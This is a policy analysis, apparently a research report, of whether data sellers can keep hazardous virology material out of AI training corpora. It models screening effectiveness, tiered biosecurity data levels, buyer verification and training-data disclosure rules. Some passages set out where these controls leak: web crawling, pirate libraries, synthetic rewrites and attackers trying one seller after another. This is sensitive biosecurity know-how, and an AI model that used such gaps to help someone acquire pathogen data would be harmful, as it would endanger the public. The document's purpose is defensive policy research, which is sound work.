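Suppose, using invented figures, that 30% of hazardous items arrive by licence, that screening catches 90% of those, and that half of the caught items also exist in open copies that the developer collects anyway. Screening then reduces the hazardous items in the training data by 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 13.5%. The small licensed share limits this reduction most. Raising that share to 100% would bring the reduction to 45%, compared with 27% if none of the caught items had open copies and 15% if screening were perfect.

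| Change to the example | Reduction in hazardous material |
|---|---|
| None | 13.5% |
| Screening catches everything (*r* = 1) | 15% |
| No caught item has an open copy (*u* = 1) | 27% |
| Every hazardous item arrives by licence (*c* = 1) | 45% |

Doubling any term would double the result, but recall is already 90% and can barely rise. Better screening technology, the part of the proposal engineers could most readily improve, therefore adds only 1.5 percentage points. Coverage has the most room to rise, followed by the share without open copies.

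In practice those two terms are hard to change independently. A court ruling against unlicensed training would raise coverage, but most of the newly licensed pages would still be on the web for anyone willing to ignore the ruling. The important quantity is the product *c* × *u*, the share of hazardous items that arrive by licence and could not have arrived any other way. It is 15% in the example. For journal articles it can't be much above half if Delta Think's figure applies to dangerous papers, and preprints, expired embargoes and pirated copies all lower it further.

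A 13.5% reduction would probably change a model very little. If Marosi and Antal's formula for partial removal holds for biology, the chance of a correct answer would fall from 80% to about 78% for both the weaker and the stronger model. The calculation also counts every item equally, although one complete protocol could help an attacker more than a thousand abstracts. A seller that held the only copies of the few most useful documents would have a larger effect than these percentages suggest.

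### Other ways to get the same material

Crawling the open web is the most damaging substitute, because a developer can do it without anyone's agreement and public text was enough to teach O'Brien and colleagues' model. Defenders of data controls can reply that developers should filter what they crawl, which costs little. This is a good argument for filtering, but it does little to support licensed markets, because the developer does the filtering without the sellers.

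Public datasets are somewhat easier to clean than the web as a whole. Many projects download the same few collections, so cleaning a popular one would affect everyone who downloaded it afterwards. But older copies would survive, and anyone who wanted the removed documents could find them by comparing the two versions. Cleaning would still protect against developers picking up hazardous text by accident, which may be how most of them get it.

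Pirate libraries weaken the assumption that a paywall keeps an article out of reach. In May 2026 Elsevier, a major publisher of scientific journals, sued Meta along with four other publishers and the novelist Scott Turow. They allege that Meta copied books and journal articles from the pirate sites LibGen and Anna's Archive to train its Llama models, deliberately bypassing the market for licences (Michigan Public, 2026). The complaint refers to "millions of copyrighted works" (quoted in Fortune, 2026), and Meta says it will fight the case.

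If the publishers are right, Meta obtained journal articles that no seller had a chance to withhold. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement showed that piracy has become expensive for companies with money to lose, but the risk of such a settlement does not deter an anonymous group that fine-tunes an open-weight model on a few thousand stolen papers.

Synthetic data lets a developer keep the content of a paper without keeping its text. O'Brien and colleagues did this for a harmless reason, to give their classifier more varied examples. They had a language model rewrite each proxy paper as an article, a lecture and an exam, and told it to preserve the technical terms and numerical findings in the first two. They produced about 90,000 rewritten documents, including versions of ordinary biology papers, using roughly 0.4% as much computing as they used to train their main model. A developer could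 do the same with one licensed or stolen copy and train on the rewrites, and a search for the original wording would miss them.

Hausenloy and colleagues argue that a model that never acquired a dangerous capability can't write the text that would teach it to another model, so controls on the original data should carry over to synthetic data. They see two gaps in this argument. Developers usually add safeguards after pretraining, so an earlier internal version of a model could still write dangerous text. The argument also holds only among developers who follow the rules, because a model trained without these controls could supply everyone else. They propose that developers document their synthetic data and secure the software that generates it. The developer would have to provide this documentation, since no sale takes place.

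The same problem arises with any developer outside the jurisdiction that makes the rules. If such a developer trains a model on unfiltered data and releases the parameters, people everywhere can use it. Hausenloy and colleagues call for international coordination, which is hard to achieve. Sellers have one advantage over governments, because a publisher can refuse a buyer in any country. But one publisher's refusal doesn't bind anyone else, and publishers are spread across countries too. Times Higher Education's *Publishers to share 20 million research papers with AI start-up* (2026) describes a deal in which six publishers supply Redpine, a Swedish company that gives AI firms access to non-public data. They include the British BMJ Group and Wanfang Data, a Chinese collection of academic research.

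Retrieval can supply a model with papers that are not in its training data, so even a filtered model can use them. Some of the most relevant journals are becoming available this way. In October 2025 Wiley announced that the American Society for Microbiology would join its AI Gateway, which infoDOCKET's *Wiley Announces Launch of AI Gateway* (2025) describes as connecting publishers' content to systems such as Claude and Perplexity. The database company EBSCO supplies Perplexity with full-text journals, according to Information Today's *EBSCO launches EBSCOhost AI Exchange and partners with Perplexity's Premium Sources*.

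Defenders' best reply is that retrieval leaves the seller some control after the sale. Redpine pays publishers and authors each time it uses a paper, which requires counting the uses. A service that counts uses could also check who is asking, refuse particular requests, or withdraw a paper that turns out to be dangerous. The seller can do none of these things once a model has trained on the paper. This reply assumes that the user goes through the licensed service, but someone with an open-weight model and a downloaded copy of the paper would not.

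### Data that few people hold

Coverage could be high for new or unpublished experimental data. Suppose a company has measured how thousands of mutations affect a viral protein and has not shared the results. A crawler can't find them, and a language model asked to write a synthetic version could only guess. A developer that wants the measurements has to get them from the company, pay someone to repeat the work, or steal them.

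With invented figures again, if 90% of such material would reach developers by licence, screening caught 90% of that, and 95% of the caught items had no other copy, withholding the caught items would keep out 77% of the material (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.95). That is almost six times the reduction in the earlier example, with the same quality of screening.

Refusing to license a company's private measurements works partly because nobody trains on them unless the company releases them. A growing market for this kind of data therefore creates risk, because each licence exposes data that would otherwise stay private. It would be useful to decide now, while few such sales have happened, what should never be sold.

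The advantage also tends to be temporary, because academic scientists publish their results, often as a preprint first, and a seller loses control over a finding when the paper appears with its data. Tiered access to new pathogen data could prolong that control. Companies have less reason to publish and may keep results private indefinitely.

Nobody knows how much of the danger lies in unpublished data, and it probably depends on the attacker. A novice trying to make a known pathogen needs established methods, which are in the published literature. Private measurements would be more useful to a skilled team designing something new, which is the threat that Anthropic's higher CB-2 threshold covers, though such a team may be able to do some of the experiments itself.

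## What a data seller could check, withhold or refuse

The fourth premise is that sellers can recognise hazardous material and withhold it. A company that has measured how mutations affect a virus knows what its data contains, but a publisher with millions of articles has to search for the dangerous ones and will make mistakes.

### Screening the catalogue

The simplest control is for the seller to filter everything it licenses and withhold what the filter flags. Few sellers seem to do this. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), a paper for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation, describes one that does. This small foundation collects biological datasets for training AI and removes by hand sequences that match known pathogens or toxins.

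The foundation compares strings of letters with a list, but a publisher has to judge what a piece of prose would help someone do. Very few of its articles would help anyone do harm, so even a good filter can flag more harmless articles than hazardous ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a publisher has 10 million articles, of which 0.1% are hazardous, and that its filter catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest.

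- Hazardous articles: 10,000,000 × 0.001 = 10,000
- Hazardous articles flagged: 10,000 × 0.95 = 9,500
- Harmless articles flagged: 9,990,000 × 0.02 = 199,800
- Precision: 9,500 / (9,500 + 199,800) ≈ 4.5%

The filter flags about 209,000 articles, 21 harmless ones for every hazardous one, and still misses 500 hazardous articles. To make half the flags correct, the publisher would have to cut the false-positive rate from 2% to about 0.1%. The 2% figure is not pessimistic, since one DNA screening tool listed by the Center for Health Security at Johns Hopkins University has an advertised rate below 2%, and matching DNA is easier than classifying articles.

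If an expert spent ten minutes on each flagged article, the review would take about 35,000 hours, or 20 people working for a year. At $60 an hour, it would cost $2.1 million, a fifth of what Taylor & Francis reportedly got from Microsoft.

The publisher could skip the review and withhold everything the filter flagged. Those articles make up 2.1% of the catalogue, but they would cluster in a few subjects. If they all fell among a million articles on microbiology and infectious disease, a fifth of the articles in that field would be missing from the licensed archive. Models trained on the rest might know less about antibiotics and vaccines, and drug companies would lose some of the specialised papers they pay for.

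A second filter could recheck the flagged articles. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first filter's, it would keep 9,025 hazardous articles and 3,996 harmless ones on the list, for a precision of 69%. Real filters probably make similar mistakes, such as both flagging the same harmless vaccine study.

Expert reviewers disagree too. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, which makes synthetic DNA, described one such review at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025). The report under review, by his company and Microsoft, covered how AI-designed proteins could slip past DNA screening. He said reviewers' opinions varied with their tolerance for risk, and the most cautious could have outsized influence because information tends to be removed until everyone is satisfied. Nick Sofroniew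 of EvolutionaryScale said his company's reviewers had agreed fairly easily, perhaps because it asked them to consider only concrete, immediate risks. A publisher could narrow its question in the same way, but it would then miss some less obvious dangers.

### Labelling passages and marking documents

A seller could instead deliver the whole article and label the risky passages, such as a methods paragraph that gives quantities and temperatures. The developer's software would then mask those passages during training. Rathi and Radford's experiments suggest that removing fragments takes away much less useful knowledge than removing documents. The developer would also lose less text to false alarms. If the labelled passages make up 5% of each flagged article, the loss in the example falls from 2% of the archive's text to about 0.1%.

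No seller appears to offer such labels. One risk of offering them is that a dishonest buyer could use them to find the most dangerous paragraphs and train on those alone.

Canary tokens are simpler. An author or publisher puts a unique string of characters in a document and registers it, and developers search their corpora for registered strings and drop the documents that contain them. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest canary tokens for particularly dangerous data. Designers of AI tests already put such strings in their question files so that developers can keep the questions out of training.

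Searching documents for a marker string takes little computation and almost never flags the wrong document. It also works on copies that a crawler finds, which remain available even if a seller refuses to license the document. A finished model that can complete the string has very probably trained on a marked document.

All of this works only if developers cooperate. Copies made before a document was marked lack the string, and software that extracts or rewrites text can drop it. Hostile readers could search the web for registered strings to find the documents most useful to them. Someone would also have to check entries in the register, since otherwise people could mark harmless papers just to keep them out of models.

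### Five levels of pathogen data

Sellers could also offer different material to different buyers. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed plan for this. It sorts biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), according to how much each type would help a model learn something dangerous. The name resembles that of laboratory biosafety levels, but the numbers do not correspond.

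| Level | What a model could learn | Examples | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | None of the things below | The vast majority of biological data | Open, with optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in the genomes and proteins of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Viral sequences and protein structures | Managed access |
| BDL-2 | For virus families that could cause pandemics in animals: how they cross to humans, which hosts they infect, how long they survive in the environment, how they evade detection | Sequences labelled with their function, and measurements of binding to human and animal tissue | Accredited identity |
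| BDL-3 | For virus families likely to infect humans: how they spread, cause severe disease, evade immunity and resist treatment | Laboratory tests of those properties, animal experiments, and transmission rates of variants | Approval of the use |
| BDL-4 | For virus families that could cause human pandemics: what makes a variant spread more, do more harm or evade immunity better than known natural strains | Data on variants that have shown such enhancements | Pre-screening |

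Each level adds technical controls to those of the level below. At BDL-1 the host keeps access logs, limits how much each user can download, records the stated purpose and looks for odd behaviour, such as a burst of downloads a week before someone leaves a job. BDL-2 adds physical security keys and watermarks. Several three-letter DNA codes can specify the same amino acid, so a laboratory can hide a watermark in its choice of codes without changing the protein.

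At BDL-3 and above, the data stays inside a trusted research environment, a closed computing system like the one the All of Us programme uses. Only checked results can leave. The host also plants decoys, such as a protein that could never fold, and treats any access to one as a warning. BDL-4 adds facial recognition and a full record of where the data came from.

The weights of a model trained on the most hazardous data would stay inside the closed environment. A developer would therefore buy supervised use of the data instead of a copy, and could not publish the model's weights. OpenSAFELY already works this way for health records in England, though such systems have not yet handled large AI training runs. Some other tools are less mature. Bloomfield and colleagues say that keeping watermarks intact through editing or laboratory work is difficult, and that hiding data from the people analysing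 it may be impossible.

The ranking depends on the assumption that measurements of what a virus does are more dangerous than its sequence alone. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2025) describes the shortage of such functional data as a current barrier to more capable models. But several models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone, and Bloomfield and colleagues accept that they would have to revise the levels if that approach worked broadly.

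The rules would cover only newly created data, because it is too late to control sequences that are already public. Scientists would classify a dataset before collecting it, so the controls would be in place before anyone else had a copy. Data on a pathogen causing a serious outbreak would be exempt, because that is when rapid sharing does the most good.

Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board rather than leave classification to the people who hold the data. They want clear rules that apply to private companies as well as to government-funded scientists. They think full self-regulation is probably inappropriate because research institutions and funders are not objective enough about the risks of their own work. The same doubt applies to a voluntary code among data sellers.

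The plan does little about chatbots. In Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), Jassi Pannu, who co-wrote the plan, says the concern is not off-the-shelf versions of ChatGPT and Claude. The levels list experimental data but no prose, so a published laboratory protocol would presumably fall in BDL-0. A seller of private measurements could use the levels almost unchanged, but a journal publisher would need levels that also cover prose.

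### Judging the buyer

Hausenloy and colleagues would also require data vendors to verify who is asking for certain datasets and report their names to the government. Banks have similar duties under know-your-customer rules. A vendor would need a way to decide whether a customer is legitimate.

Carter and Butchello give the most practical guidance for data sellers. They wrote it for biological AI tools, but much of it also applies to data, and one of their interviewees described such tools as a condensed form of the data behind them. They assign each tool to one of four risk levels. Anyone may have a full copy of a level 1 tool. The checks for a full copy of a tool at the other three levels are as follows.

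- **Level 2:** a working email address or phone number, and an affiliation with an institution or group that has a legitimate interest.
- **Level 3:** a reason for access, a video call or a government identity document, and signs that the person belongs to the scientific community, such as publications or conference talks.
- **Level 4:** a specific project that needs the tool, confirmed by grant documents, institutional oversight or a colleague who knows the plans.

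If the owner keeps the tool on its own computers and lets people send it requests, the requirements drop by one level, because the owner can watch how they use it. A data seller that supplied documents for retrieval could relax its checks for the same reason, but one that delivered a complete training archive could not.

Some holders of biological data already run checks like these. Users of GISAID, a database of influenza and other viral genomes, are asked to register with an institutional email address and accept its terms. After the study that Diggans described appeared in *Science*, Microsoft and a biosecurity organisation announced tiered access to some of the data behind it. That is a precedent for publishing a finding while withholding the parts most useful to an attacker.

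The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, notes that people can pass such checks with stolen identities, and that the checks add delay and raise privacy concerns. The checks also screen only the buyer of the data, while the danger comes from whoever later uses the model. OpenAI or Anthropic would pass every check on the list, as would a university group that planned to release its model's weights to everyone.

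### Terms on use and resale

A contract can deal with some of that danger. For tools at level 2, Carter and Butchello want a licence that lets the recipient pass a copy only to other identifiable, legitimate users. At levels 3 and 4, they want the licence to forbid further sharing and the recipient to sign it instead of clicking a box. A data licence could copy these terms and add one about models, such as a ban on releasing the weights of any model the buyer trains on the data. Without that clause, a developer could obey a ban on resale and still give away most of what its model learned from the data.

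Academic licences already restrict use by limiting how much text a model may reproduce. Enforcing such restrictions would be harder, because a seller can see the breach when its archive turns up on a rival site but can rarely tell which model trained on which article. Drafting licences is also expensive. Several of the organisations that Carter and Butchello interviewed complained of legal fees and asked for standard templates, which do not yet exist.

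### What DNA companies have learned

Companies that make synthetic DNA have worked on this problem for about two decades. They manufacture sequences that customers send them, so they can check both the order and the customer. Private firms developed screening software for voluntary use in the mid-2000s, after scientists built poliovirus from scratch in 2002 (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*). Diggans told the National Academies that more than 40 companies now belong to a consortium that sets common practices.

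About 200 companies make gene-length DNA, so most are outside the consortium. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), whose authors work for a foundation that funds screening projects, models an attacker who tries one supplier after another. In the model, raising the share of suppliers that screen from 10% to 20% changes almost nothing, because the attacker easily finds one that doesn't. Protection improves rapidly once the share passes 50–60%. The authors recommend a target of 80% and think incomplete coverage can work as long as attackers can't tell which suppliers screen and risk a police investigation if they order from one that does.

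The same coverage would probably give less protection with data sellers than with DNA suppliers. Suppose that 80% of data sellers screened requests, that each of those refused 90% of the requests it should, and that all sellers held the same material. A randomly chosen seller would refuse with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A buyer who tried three sellers would be refused by all of them with probability 0.72³ ≈ 0.37, and so would get the material about 63% of the time. A refused DNA order may bring in the police before the buyer tries again, whereas a developer that asks for a virology archive has broken no law and can ask another seller.

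Some suppliers understandably don't screen, since nobody is known to have made a weapon from synthetic DNA and they would be paying for a public benefit. IFP cites a study in which a human check of one customer cost $14.04, or 7–20% of a typical order of $70 to $210. With AI doing most of the work, the cost fell to $1.18, or under 2%. Better technology may therefore remove much of the expense for data sellers too, but they would still need a reason to start screening.

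DNA suppliers also lack an official list of what to look for. No government has published a sufficiently detailed standard, although a voluntary group has classified more than 1.1 million sequences. Publishers have not begun to agree on an equivalent for text.

Self-reporting by DNA suppliers did not work well. A 2024 American framework only required them to declare that they screened orders, and later tests found that some did it badly. On 5 November 2026 the White House replaced the framework. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that recipients of federal life-science funding will have to buy from certified suppliers, which must check every order of 50 or more DNA letters, verify their customers, and keep records for at least eight years. A government laboratory will test the screening tools and the suppliers, and a recipient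 that breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

This arrangement works through the buyers. A government could likewise require AI developers with public contracts to license data only from sellers that pass a test. It would then deal with a few large developers instead of having to find every broker. NTI points out that suppliers with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening. A data requirement would share this weakness and have a second one. Unlike a laboratory, which cannot download DNA, a developer that finds certified sellers too restrictive can crawl the web for much of the same text.

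### Whether the seller's filter adds anything

The main objection to seller screening is that developers can do the job better themselves. O'Brien and colleagues' filter used less than 1% of the computing needed for training, and a developer can run one like it over crawled pages, public datasets and licensed articles. The developer has to filter anyway, because most hazardous text probably arrives without a licence. Using one filter also means applying the same standard to all the text, whereas publishers might each apply their own. If the definition of hazardous changes, the developer can filter again for its next model, but a publisher cannot take back what it has delivered. If both use the same tool, the publisher's screening removes nothing that the developer's would have missed.

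Even if the seller's filter were quite different from the developer's, it would add little. Suppose that 30% of hazardous material arrives under licence, that each filter catches 95% of the hazardous material it screens, and that their errors are independent. The developer's filter alone would leave 5% of the hazardous material in the corpus. Adding the seller's filter would reduce that by 1.4 percentage points (0.3 × 0.95 × 0.05), to 3.6%.

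Small amounts of remaining data may matter more than their size suggests. Under Marosi and Antal's formula, which is untested in biology, a strong model's chance of a correct answer would fall from 80% to about 20% with the developer's filter alone, and to 16% if the seller also withheld articles. The 16% figure is close to a best case because it assumes that no other copies of those articles exist.

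One argument for seller screening is that a publisher knows more about an article than what is in its text. It has the subject classification, the referees' comments and perhaps a record that an editor asked for a method to be removed. This information would help most with borderline papers, which automatic filters handle worst. That is a good reason for publishers to pass on labels, but the developer could then use them to remove the papers itself. A broker that bought the archive third-hand may have none of this information.

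Another reply is that a seller can be held liable. The contract could require the seller to promise that it had screened the archive and to pay damages if it had not, which would be useful if the developer were in another country or had gone out of business. Normally the developer seems the better target, because it chose what to train on and released the model. Tracing a particular harm to one seller's article would also be very difficult.

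The most convincing reply is that when material is unpublished and not on the open web, only its owner can refuse a developer who wants it. A developer's filter works only if the developer wants to remove the material, and a team fine-tuning an open-weight model for virology may want exactly what the filter would take out. The owner also doesn't need an elaborate classifier, because it knows which experiments it ran. The objection therefore fails for unpublished data, where the fourth premise is probably true, though it is largely right about published articles.

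### What sellers are paid for

Data sellers earn more by delivering more. Developers want complete archives, and a flat fee for everything gives a publisher no reason to leave anything out. A publisher that withheld 2% of its catalogue would be selling a worse product, with gaps in the subjects that pharmaceutical buyers value most. A competitor with similar articles could fill those gaps.

DNA suppliers that screen have the same complaint about competitors that don't, and have repeatedly asked governments for rules that bind everyone. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), which life scientists, technologists and former White House officials signed in June, calls for mandatory screening. Pressure from customers can also help. IFP spoke to a German supplier that began using a premium screening tool because its customers wanted to remain eligible for American research grants. AI developers could put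 similar pressure on data sellers by refusing to buy unscreened archives, though a developer that cared enough to insist on screening would probably already be running its own filter.

### Lists that guide misuse

To withhold articles consistently, a seller needs a list of what to withhold, and an attacker would find that list useful. SecureDNA, a non-profit screening service, says that if a database of hazardous genetic sequences is public, its keepers cannot add a newly discovered threat without giving adversaries a blueprint. *Beyond sequence similarity* (2026) warns that data about dangerous biological functions is sensitive in itself. It recommends that developers of new screening methods start with well-known toxins, about which little is still secret.

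Such a list would be very hard to keep secret. Publishers' websites would still show the title and abstract of every article, so a licensee could find the withheld articles by comparing the website with the archive it received. It would then know which articles experts considered dangerous. A publisher could hide its choices by withholding entire journals or subject areas, but that would do much more harm to ordinary research.

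SecureDNA uses cryptography to screen DNA orders. Its software checks short pieces of an order against a list of hazards without revealing what the order is, and it is also designed to keep unpublished hazards secret. A similar method could find exact copies of a withheld article, but probably not a paraphrase. If the list of withheld articles were secret, authors who didn't know their paper was on it couldn't object.

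### The power of gatekeepers

A seller's mistakes and excessive caution would mainly harm people working against disease. *Responsible AI in biotechnology* (2025) cites the World Health Organization's view that sharing pathogen genomes is crucial for detecting and responding to epidemics. Sofroniew told the National Academies' workshop that leaving viral data out of ESM3 had made the model less valuable to researchers who study viruses or develop vaccines. EvolutionaryScale made that decision for one model, but a large publisher would make it for every developer that licensed its archive.

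Small developers would have the most trouble passing the checks. Carter and Butchello's interviewees worried that tests of legitimacy favour people at rich, established institutions over newer groups, especially in the Global South. One wanted a human to make the decision because automated checks would miss unusual but honest applicants. Another said that some scientists may be afraid to identify themselves because they could lose funding over their research interests. Unlike a leading AI company, a two-person start-up has no lawyers to complete the forms and can't afford to commission whatever a publisher refuses to sell.

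Established firms might welcome the rules, because a few publishers and AI developers could write standards for hazardous data that their smaller competitors could not afford to meet. This would be a form of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of its own regulation. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists the same risk for DNA screening.

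Bloomfield and colleagues cite the US National Institutes of Health, whose committees decide who may use human genetic data, as a warning. Some requests take months, applicants have called some decisions arbitrary, and appeals are difficult or impossible. Their plan therefore guarantees applicants a deadline for decisions and an appeal to an independent body. A private publisher does not have to offer either, and could turn away a developer for commercial reasons while citing safety.

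Hosted access could help smaller users, because they would not need powerful computers or much technical skill to work with the material. But Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative told the same workshop that independent academics and small start-ups could not afford to run managed access themselves, and that government funders would have to support it.

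## Recording what a model was trained on

Even a seller that doesn't screen its data knows what it delivered and to whom. The fifth premise is that outsiders can check what data a developer used. The weak conclusion is only that licensed markets can help document it. Both depend on what kind of record exists, and people use "transparency" to mean at least four kinds. The table illustrates them with a licensed virology journal.

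| Record | What it would contain | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| List of sources | The publisher's name | What the archive contains |
| Description of content | 40,000 virology articles, mostly in English | Which articles they are and who has handled them |
| Provenance | Each article's identifier and licence, and every firm that passed it on or altered it | Whether the developer trained on it |
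| Proof of use | Evidence that the stated data, and no other data, produced the model | Whether that data is dangerous |

Only proof of use would fully satisfy the fifth premise, because a list doesn't show what is missing from it. In a copyright case in California, Meta identified nine magazine issues from a 17-year period as training material. According to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*, the judge told Meta's lawyer that the likelihood that it had used only nine "seems rather fanciful to me".

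### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act requires anyone who offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU to publish a summary of its training content, even if the model is free and open. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form. How much a developer must disclose depends on how it got the data.

| Source of the data | Required disclosure |
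|---|---|
| Public datasets | Name and link for each large one, and a general description of the rest |
| Data licensed from rights holders or their agents | Whether there is any, and whether it is text, images, video or audio |
| Other private datasets | Names if publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| Pages the developer crawled | Crawler names and behaviour, collection dates, types of site, and the top 10% of domain names by amount of content |
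| User data | Whether the developer used any, from which services, and in what form |
| Synthetic data | Whether the developer used any, in what form, and which models generated it |

Developers therefore disclose much less about licensed data than about crawled data. They must even describe the contents of a dataset bought from an intermediary without the rights holders' permission, but not those of a properly licensed one. The Commission's reason is that the owners of licensed works are parties to the contracts. This makes sense for copyright, since a publisher that sold its archive already knows about the sale, but not for safety, because a biosecurity official is not a party to the contract.

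The template has other safety gaps. Developers must describe how they removed illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material, but most hazardous biology is legal to publish, so a biosecurity filter could go unmentioned. Developers don't have to give the proportions of their data sources, and the mandatory sections don't cover documents that a model only retrieves while answering. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, may check that a developer has filled in the template correctly, but it will not check whether particular works went into training.

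The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also evaluate models and restrict access to them, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It has also opened a channel for whistleblowers, who might reveal a dataset a developer left off the form.

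The evaluation unit had only 36 staff just before enforcement began (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026), and the Commission has been criticized for the pace and resourcing of enforcement (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, 2026). Developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models they released before August 2025.

### What California requires

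California's training data law, AB 2013, goes further, at least as written. Since January 2026, developers have had to post a "high-level summary" of the datasets used to develop any generative AI system released in 2022 or later that they offer to Californians. The law applies whether or not users pay (California Legislature, 2024). According to the National Law Review, it counts testing, validating and fine-tuning a system as training it.

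*Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) summarises the 12 topics listed in the law. Developers must identify the sources or owners of their datasets, say whether they bought or licensed the data, describe its types and estimate the number of data points. They must also say whether they cleaned or processed the data and why, which would presumably cover a biosecurity filter. A developer that licensed a virology journal would apparently have to identify the publisher or the journal.

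In practice the disclosures have been vaguer. The law does not define "high-level" and has no provisions on trade secrets, as Conventus Law points out. OpenAI's disclosure covers its systems together and lists licensed data only as a broad category, alongside public internet sources, synthetic data, and data from users and human labellers. The law sets no penalties of its own, though the state could probably sue under its general law against unfair competition.

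Elon Musk's company xAI is challenging AB 2013 in federal court. It argues that the law compels speech in violation of the First Amendment, is too vague, and takes its trade secrets. California replies that the summaries are ordinary factual disclosures about a product. In March 2026, a district judge refused to block enforcement while the case continues. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had not published a decision by 28 November. One of its judges asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends, a question that matters to anyone who wants item-by-item records. The appeal concerns only whether to block enforcement during the case, so a court could still strike down the law later even if California wins the appeal.

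### How much developers disclose

The best independent check on the European summaries is *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, by Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026). In January 2026 they looked for summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI and found none. The duty to publish summaries already applied to new models, but enforcement was seven months away. They found four summaries from smaller developers and a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4. They scored all five on up to 242 points, such as whether an answer was clear and complete.

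| Model | Private data section: transparency | Whole document: transparency | Whole document: usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | 100% | 93% | 97% |
| Bielik v3 | 100% | 88% | 71% |
| Bria 3.2 | 100% | 87% | 95% |
| SmolLM3 | 100% | 83% | 86% |
| Phi-4 | 54% | 33% | 25% |

Bria's result is the most relevant to licensing because its developer reports training only on licensed data. It scored full marks for its private sources because the template requires so little about them. A developer can therefore score highly by answering the questions while revealing almost nothing about its data. Some developers don't answer all the questions. The Phi-4 document, for example, should state whether Microsoft used public data, but instead it says "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

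One researcher did the scoring and a second checked it, so the percentages partly reflect judgement. The broad finding agrees with Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which in December 2025 ranked training data among the most opaque aspects of AI systems. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, cites that result but doubts that longer lists would fix the problem. He argues that documentation written afterwards makes a series of improvised decisions look orderly and omits the reasons for them. Those reasons matter for hazardous data, because a developer may have kept a collection of laboratory protocols by oversight or to make its model good at virology. But investigators still need to know that the collection was included before they can ask why.

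### Filling in the European form

Suppose a developer trains a text model on 12 trillion tokens, 10 trillion of them crawled from 20 million websites. It also licenses a virology journal's archive of 40,000 articles. At 8,000 tokens per article, the archive contains 320 million tokens, or 0.0027% of the corpus. The main entries in the developer's EU summary might be as follows.

| Field | Entry |
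|---|---|
| Size and type of text | More than 10 trillion tokens, including web pages, scientific text and source code |
| Public datasets | Two web collections, with links |
| Licensed datasets | Yes; text |
| Other private datasets | No |
| Crawled data | One named crawler that obeys robots.txt; January 2023 to March 2026; a file of 2 million domain names |
| User data | Yes; text from the company's chatbot |
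| Synthetic data | Yes; text generated by the company's previous model |
| Removal of illegal content | Filters for child sexual abuse material and terrorist content |

A regulator could tell from this record that the model was trained on some scientific text and that the developer had bought text from somebody. The entry for licensed data would be the same if the developer had bought only cookery magazines. The regulator could not tell whether any of the licensed text was about viruses, or whether the developer had filtered out the dangerous parts.

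If the developer had instead crawled the same articles from the journal's own website, the file would have to list that website. The average site in this crawl supplies 500,000 tokens, and the journal would supply 640 times as many. At most one site in 640 can supply that much, so the journal must be in the top 10%. The regulator would still have to know which of 2 million names to look for, but under the EU's rules the articles would be easier to trace than if the developer had licensed them.

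The rule for public datasets has a different weakness, which is that a developer must name a dataset only if it makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type. If the two web collections held 1.5 trillion tokens, the threshold would be about 45 billion tokens, roughly 140 times the size of the archive. Rules based on size will tend to miss hazardous material because there is so little of it.

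### What the seller's records would add

The journal's publisher could fill many of these gaps. Its invoice would show the buyer, the date and the name of the archive, so the regulator would at least know that the sale included virology material.

A list of the articles would let a specialist look up what the publisher had sold. The publisher could add a hash of each file, a short code computed from the contents that changes if the contents do. An inspector with access to the corpus could then search it for exact copies, including any collected by web crawling, but not for reformatted or paraphrased versions.

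Hazard labels would help the inspector decide where to look first. Suppose the publisher labelled 300 of the 40,000 articles as hazardous, and the developer's filtering log shows that it removed 240 of them. The inspector could then ask why the other 60 went into training, and search the crawled pages for copies of the 240 removed articles.

These records would show what the publisher delivered but not what the developer trained on. Each seller would also have to pass them on with the data, because a firm often knows little about the supply chain beyond its direct partners. If a broker resold the archive as part of a larger package, the broker's invoice might not mention the journal.

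### Formats for keeping records

Several voluntary formats could carry this information. Datasheets and data cards are structured summaries that cover details such as a dataset's purpose, contents and collection method. They describe content well, but usually only for the dataset as a whole. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, whose members include Adobe and Microsoft, sets standards for certifying the origin and history of media files. These certificates would be less useful for training text, since developers normally extract the words and discard the rest of the file.

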